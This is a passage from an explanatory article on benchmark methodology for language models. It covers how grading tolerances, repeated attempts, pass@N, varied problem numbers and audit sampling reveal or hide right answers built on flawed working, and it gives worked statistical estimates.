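For the beam calibrations, the total was about 0.3%, so the tolerance was set at 0.5%. A tolerance of 0.2% would have caught the two offsetting errors in the version described above, but would also have rejected some sound solutions.

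To find the upper limit, the designer lists plausible mistakes and calculates how each changes the answer. Nusrat did this for 97 named mistakes, many at more than one level of difficulty, for a total of 180 combinations. When a mistake typically moved the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the grader rejected 71% to 100% of the resulting answers. When the typical effect was smaller than the tolerance, it rejected at most 48%. Leaving out either of two small instrument corrections never made a calibration fail.

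If no tolerance separates sound answers from those that rely on an approximation, the designer has to ask for a quantity that is more sensitive to the approximation. For example, if a model takes g as 10 instead of 9.81, its value for a pendulum's period is 0.95% too short, which is within a 1% tolerance, but its value for the distance an object falls in a given time is 1.9% too large, which is outside it.

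*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) sets a separate tolerance for each quantity. The tolerance is 1% or 0.1% times the largest condition number, whichever is greater, so an answer that magnifies input errors 30 times gets a tolerance of 3%. This is fairer than a flat rule because it requires similar input precision for all highly sensitive questions. Multiplying the tolerances by five didn't reverse the order of any two models, so a stable ranking doesn't show that a tolerance is tight enough to expose errors.

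Tolerances that are too tight also create extra work. *PhysMent* (2026) needed a separate rule to restore credit for correct formulas whose results differed from the key only by trivial rounding. The final review of *Physics* (2025), a university-level benchmark, removed six problems because of rounding or unstated approximations.

### Estimating double slips from wrong answers

Wrong answers can help to estimate how many right answers contain cancelling slips. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model attempts the divisibility problem 1,000 times and gives 910 answers of 44, 50 of 46 and 40 of 42. Assume that the only possible slips are the wrong division and the missing + 2:

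| | Includes the + 2 | Omits the + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct division | 44 | 42 |
| Wrong division | 46 | 44 |

If the slips are independent, the ratio of wrong to correct divisions should be the same in both columns. Let B be the number of attempts with both slips. The other 910 − B answers of 44 are then sound, so

$$\frac{B}{40} = \frac{50}{910-B}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad B(910-B) = 2000$$

The smaller solution is B ≈ 2.2. This leaves about 908 sound solutions, and 50 × 40/908 ≈ 2.2 confirms the result. About one right answer in 400 would therefore be accidentally correct. B is an expected number, and the true count could easily be 0 or 5.

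The equation has another solution, B ≈ 907.8, in which almost every attempt contains both slips. Models do make some errors nearly every time. In Nusrat's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the same distance correction in 19 of 20 radiotherapy calculations. The final answers fit both values of B equally well, but reading a few of the derivations would show which value is right.

The estimate fails if the two slips have a common cause. If the model sometimes mishandles the overlaps and makes both slips together, those attempts end on 44 and add nothing to the counts of 46 or 42. Unless the slips are assumed to be independent, the 1,000 answers are compatible with any number of double slips from 0 to 910.

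Differences between attempts also affect the estimate. Suppose half the attempts use a method in which neither slip can occur. All 90 wrong answers then come from the other 500 attempts, only 410 of which gave 44. The estimate rises to about 4.9 double slips.

Pooling counts from questions of different difficulty causes a similar problem. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports an example from tests on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. In three of four settings, treating every question as equally difficult predicted that at most 0.6% of majority answers would be wrong, but the observed share was 42% to 60%.

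Different errors can also produce the same wrong answer. A model that adds 4 at the end instead of 2 also gets 46. It can't make that error and also leave out the + 2, so answers produced this way shouldn't count towards the estimate. If they make up 20 of the 50 answers of 46, the estimate falls to 30 × 40/908, or about 1.3. Taking 60/10 as 4 also gives 46, but that error can cancel the omission, so the answers it produces should be counted.

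Nusrat's results show that an answer can easily match the value a particular mistake would give without coming from that mistake. Ten of GPT-6 Luna's calibration answers matched the values that a wrong reference temperature would give, but only three of the solutions used that temperature. All ten solutions contained the two errors that offset each other in the passing answers. For five of the seven weaker models that took the full test, wrong answers matched a named mistake only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than expected by chance.

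Asking for several quantities makes these matches more reliable. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* attributes a wrong answer to a known shortcut only if the answer matches the shortcut's result on at least 70% of the quantities that the shortcut would change.

### What repeated attempts show

When wrong attempts tend to give different answers, agreement between attempts is good evidence that an answer is right. It is weaker evidence that the derivations are sound, because all the attempts may share a flaw that doesn't change the answer. For example, a model may find the number of multiples of 3 in a range by subtracting one count from another. If it wrongly includes 0 in both counts, the errors cancel and it gets the right answer every time.

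A model may also produce the right answer without deriving it. Mang and colleagues asked their small model for final answers with no working. The right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the dataset. They suspect memorisation from training contributes to this.

Repeated wrong answers help show whether a model's errors are systematic. Nusrat ran five models twice on the same questions. GPT-6 Luna failed 20 questions both times and gave the same wrong value for 12 of them. The open model gpt-oss-120b failed 58 questions both times but repeated its wrong value for only 7. The independence assumption looks more plausible for gpt-oss-120b, although scattered answers don't prove it.

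Using several models removes some shared errors, but probably fewer than a designer would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The questions were about law, so these rates may not apply to mathematics.

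More votes can make a consistent mistake look more reliable. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on checking mathematical steps and found that majority voting reduced one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores from 76.3% to 32.0%.

### Why pass@N is especially exposed

Pass@N counts a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts has the right answer, so a single accidentally right answer is enough for credit. Suppose a model can't solve a problem soundly but has a 0.5% chance of reaching the right answer by accident on each attempt. Its chance of getting credit is 39% with 100 attempts and 72% with 256. A majority vote would almost never choose an answer that appears so rarely.

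The answer format also matters. Someone guessing at random 1,024 times among AIME's 1,000 possible answers would be right at least once on about 64% of the problems, while Mang and colleagues' small model scored 57.9%. Models don't guess evenly across the range, but the comparison shows that pass@1,024 means little on this test. When Gemini also checked the working, the model's score nearly levelled off by about 64 attempts, while the score based on final answers kept rising.

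Wang and colleagues compared pass@N with best-of-N, which keeps only the solution that a separate model rates highest. On AIME problems, pass@N scored much higher than best-of-N under final-answer grading. The gap was smaller when people checked the working, because the extra solutions that pass@N counted had a much higher false positive rate. They conclude that pass@N overstates how much a model could gain from better selection among its attempts.

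Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, tested Minerva, a Google model trained for mathematics. When the model answered each problem once, about 8% of its right answers were false positives, meaning that the reasoning was flawed or incomplete. On problems where the majority answer was wrong but exactly one of 256 attempts was right, about 30% of the right answers were false positives.

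*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K, a proposed remedy that counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a model approves the working. The remedy depends on how well that model detects errors. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested three such judges by changing one number in the middle of correct solutions. The judges still approved 92% to 98% of the altered solutions, almost the same as for untouched ones. A small gap between pass@K and CoT-Pass@K is therefore poor evidence that the working is sound.

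### Asking again with different numbers

A test designer who suspects a shortcut can choose new numbers that make it fail. For example, asking for the number of digits in 2^103 can expose the use of 0.3 for log₁₀ 2. Random exponents below 200 would work badly because the shortcut rarely fails there. *ABench-Physics* (2025) varies the numbers in its problems and gives credit only if a model answers every version correctly. That exposes flaws that depend on particular numbers, but not errors that cancel whatever the numbers are. A model may also not repeat an independent slip from its first attempt, so a right answer to the new version doesn't show that the old solution was sound.

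### Auditing a sample

If the working is available for even some solutions, reading a random sample of those with right answers gives a direct estimate. Suppose a share r of them is flawed. The chance of finding no flaws in n solutions is (1 − r)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, we set this chance to 5%:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

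With no faults in 100 solutions, the upper limit is 2.95%, or about 3%. One fault in 100 raises it to about 4.7%. Lower limits need much larger samples:

| Upper limit after finding no faults | Solutions to read |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

(These are one-sided 95% limits. Nusrat uses two-sided intervals, which are slightly wider, with upper ends of 4.8% after no events in 75 cases and 2.4% after none in 150.)

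An audit of this size can check for flawed working in general, but it will usually miss rare cancellations. If 2 of the 910 right answers in the divisibility illustration contained both slips, a reviewer would have to read about 700 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An auditor also has to read more solutions to estimate a rate than to rule out a high one. If the expected rate is near the 15.6% that Yeadon and colleagues found, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 solutions, and estimating it to within 3 points takes about 560.

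These calculations assume that the reviewer finds every fault. If the reviewer catches only 80% of faults, a clean sample of 100 solutions gives an upper limit of 3.7% instead of 3%. The calculations also assume that the solutions are independent, so 100 solutions to different questions are more informative than ten solutions to each of ten questions.

It makes sense for an auditor to read more of the right answers to hard questions, where false positives are more common, but the results then have to be weighted by the size of each group. Suppose 900 right answers come from easy questions and 1% of them are flawed, while 100 come from hard questions and 30% are flawed. The overall rate is 3.9%, but an auditor who reads 50 from each group and combines them without weighting would expect to find that 15.5% are flawed.

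### Choosing a method

The best method depends on what the designer or auditor can get:

| Available | What to do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | List likely slips and check which ones the question would hide. Be cautious where one constant answer would often pass. | Whether any particular right answer had sound working |
| Repeated answers | Match wrong answers to single slips and estimate the double slips. Report majority-vote accuracy next to pass@N, and flag questions with very few right answers. | Flaws that occur in every attempt, and slips with a common cause |
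| Control over the questions | Ask for signed, unrounded and linked quantities. Set the tolerance from calculated errors, and choose numbers that make likely shortcuts fail. | Errors that cancel before they reach any reported quantity |
| Working for some solutions | Read a random sample of right answers in full, with extra from hard questions, and weight the results. | Faults too rare for the sample size, and faults the reviewer misses |
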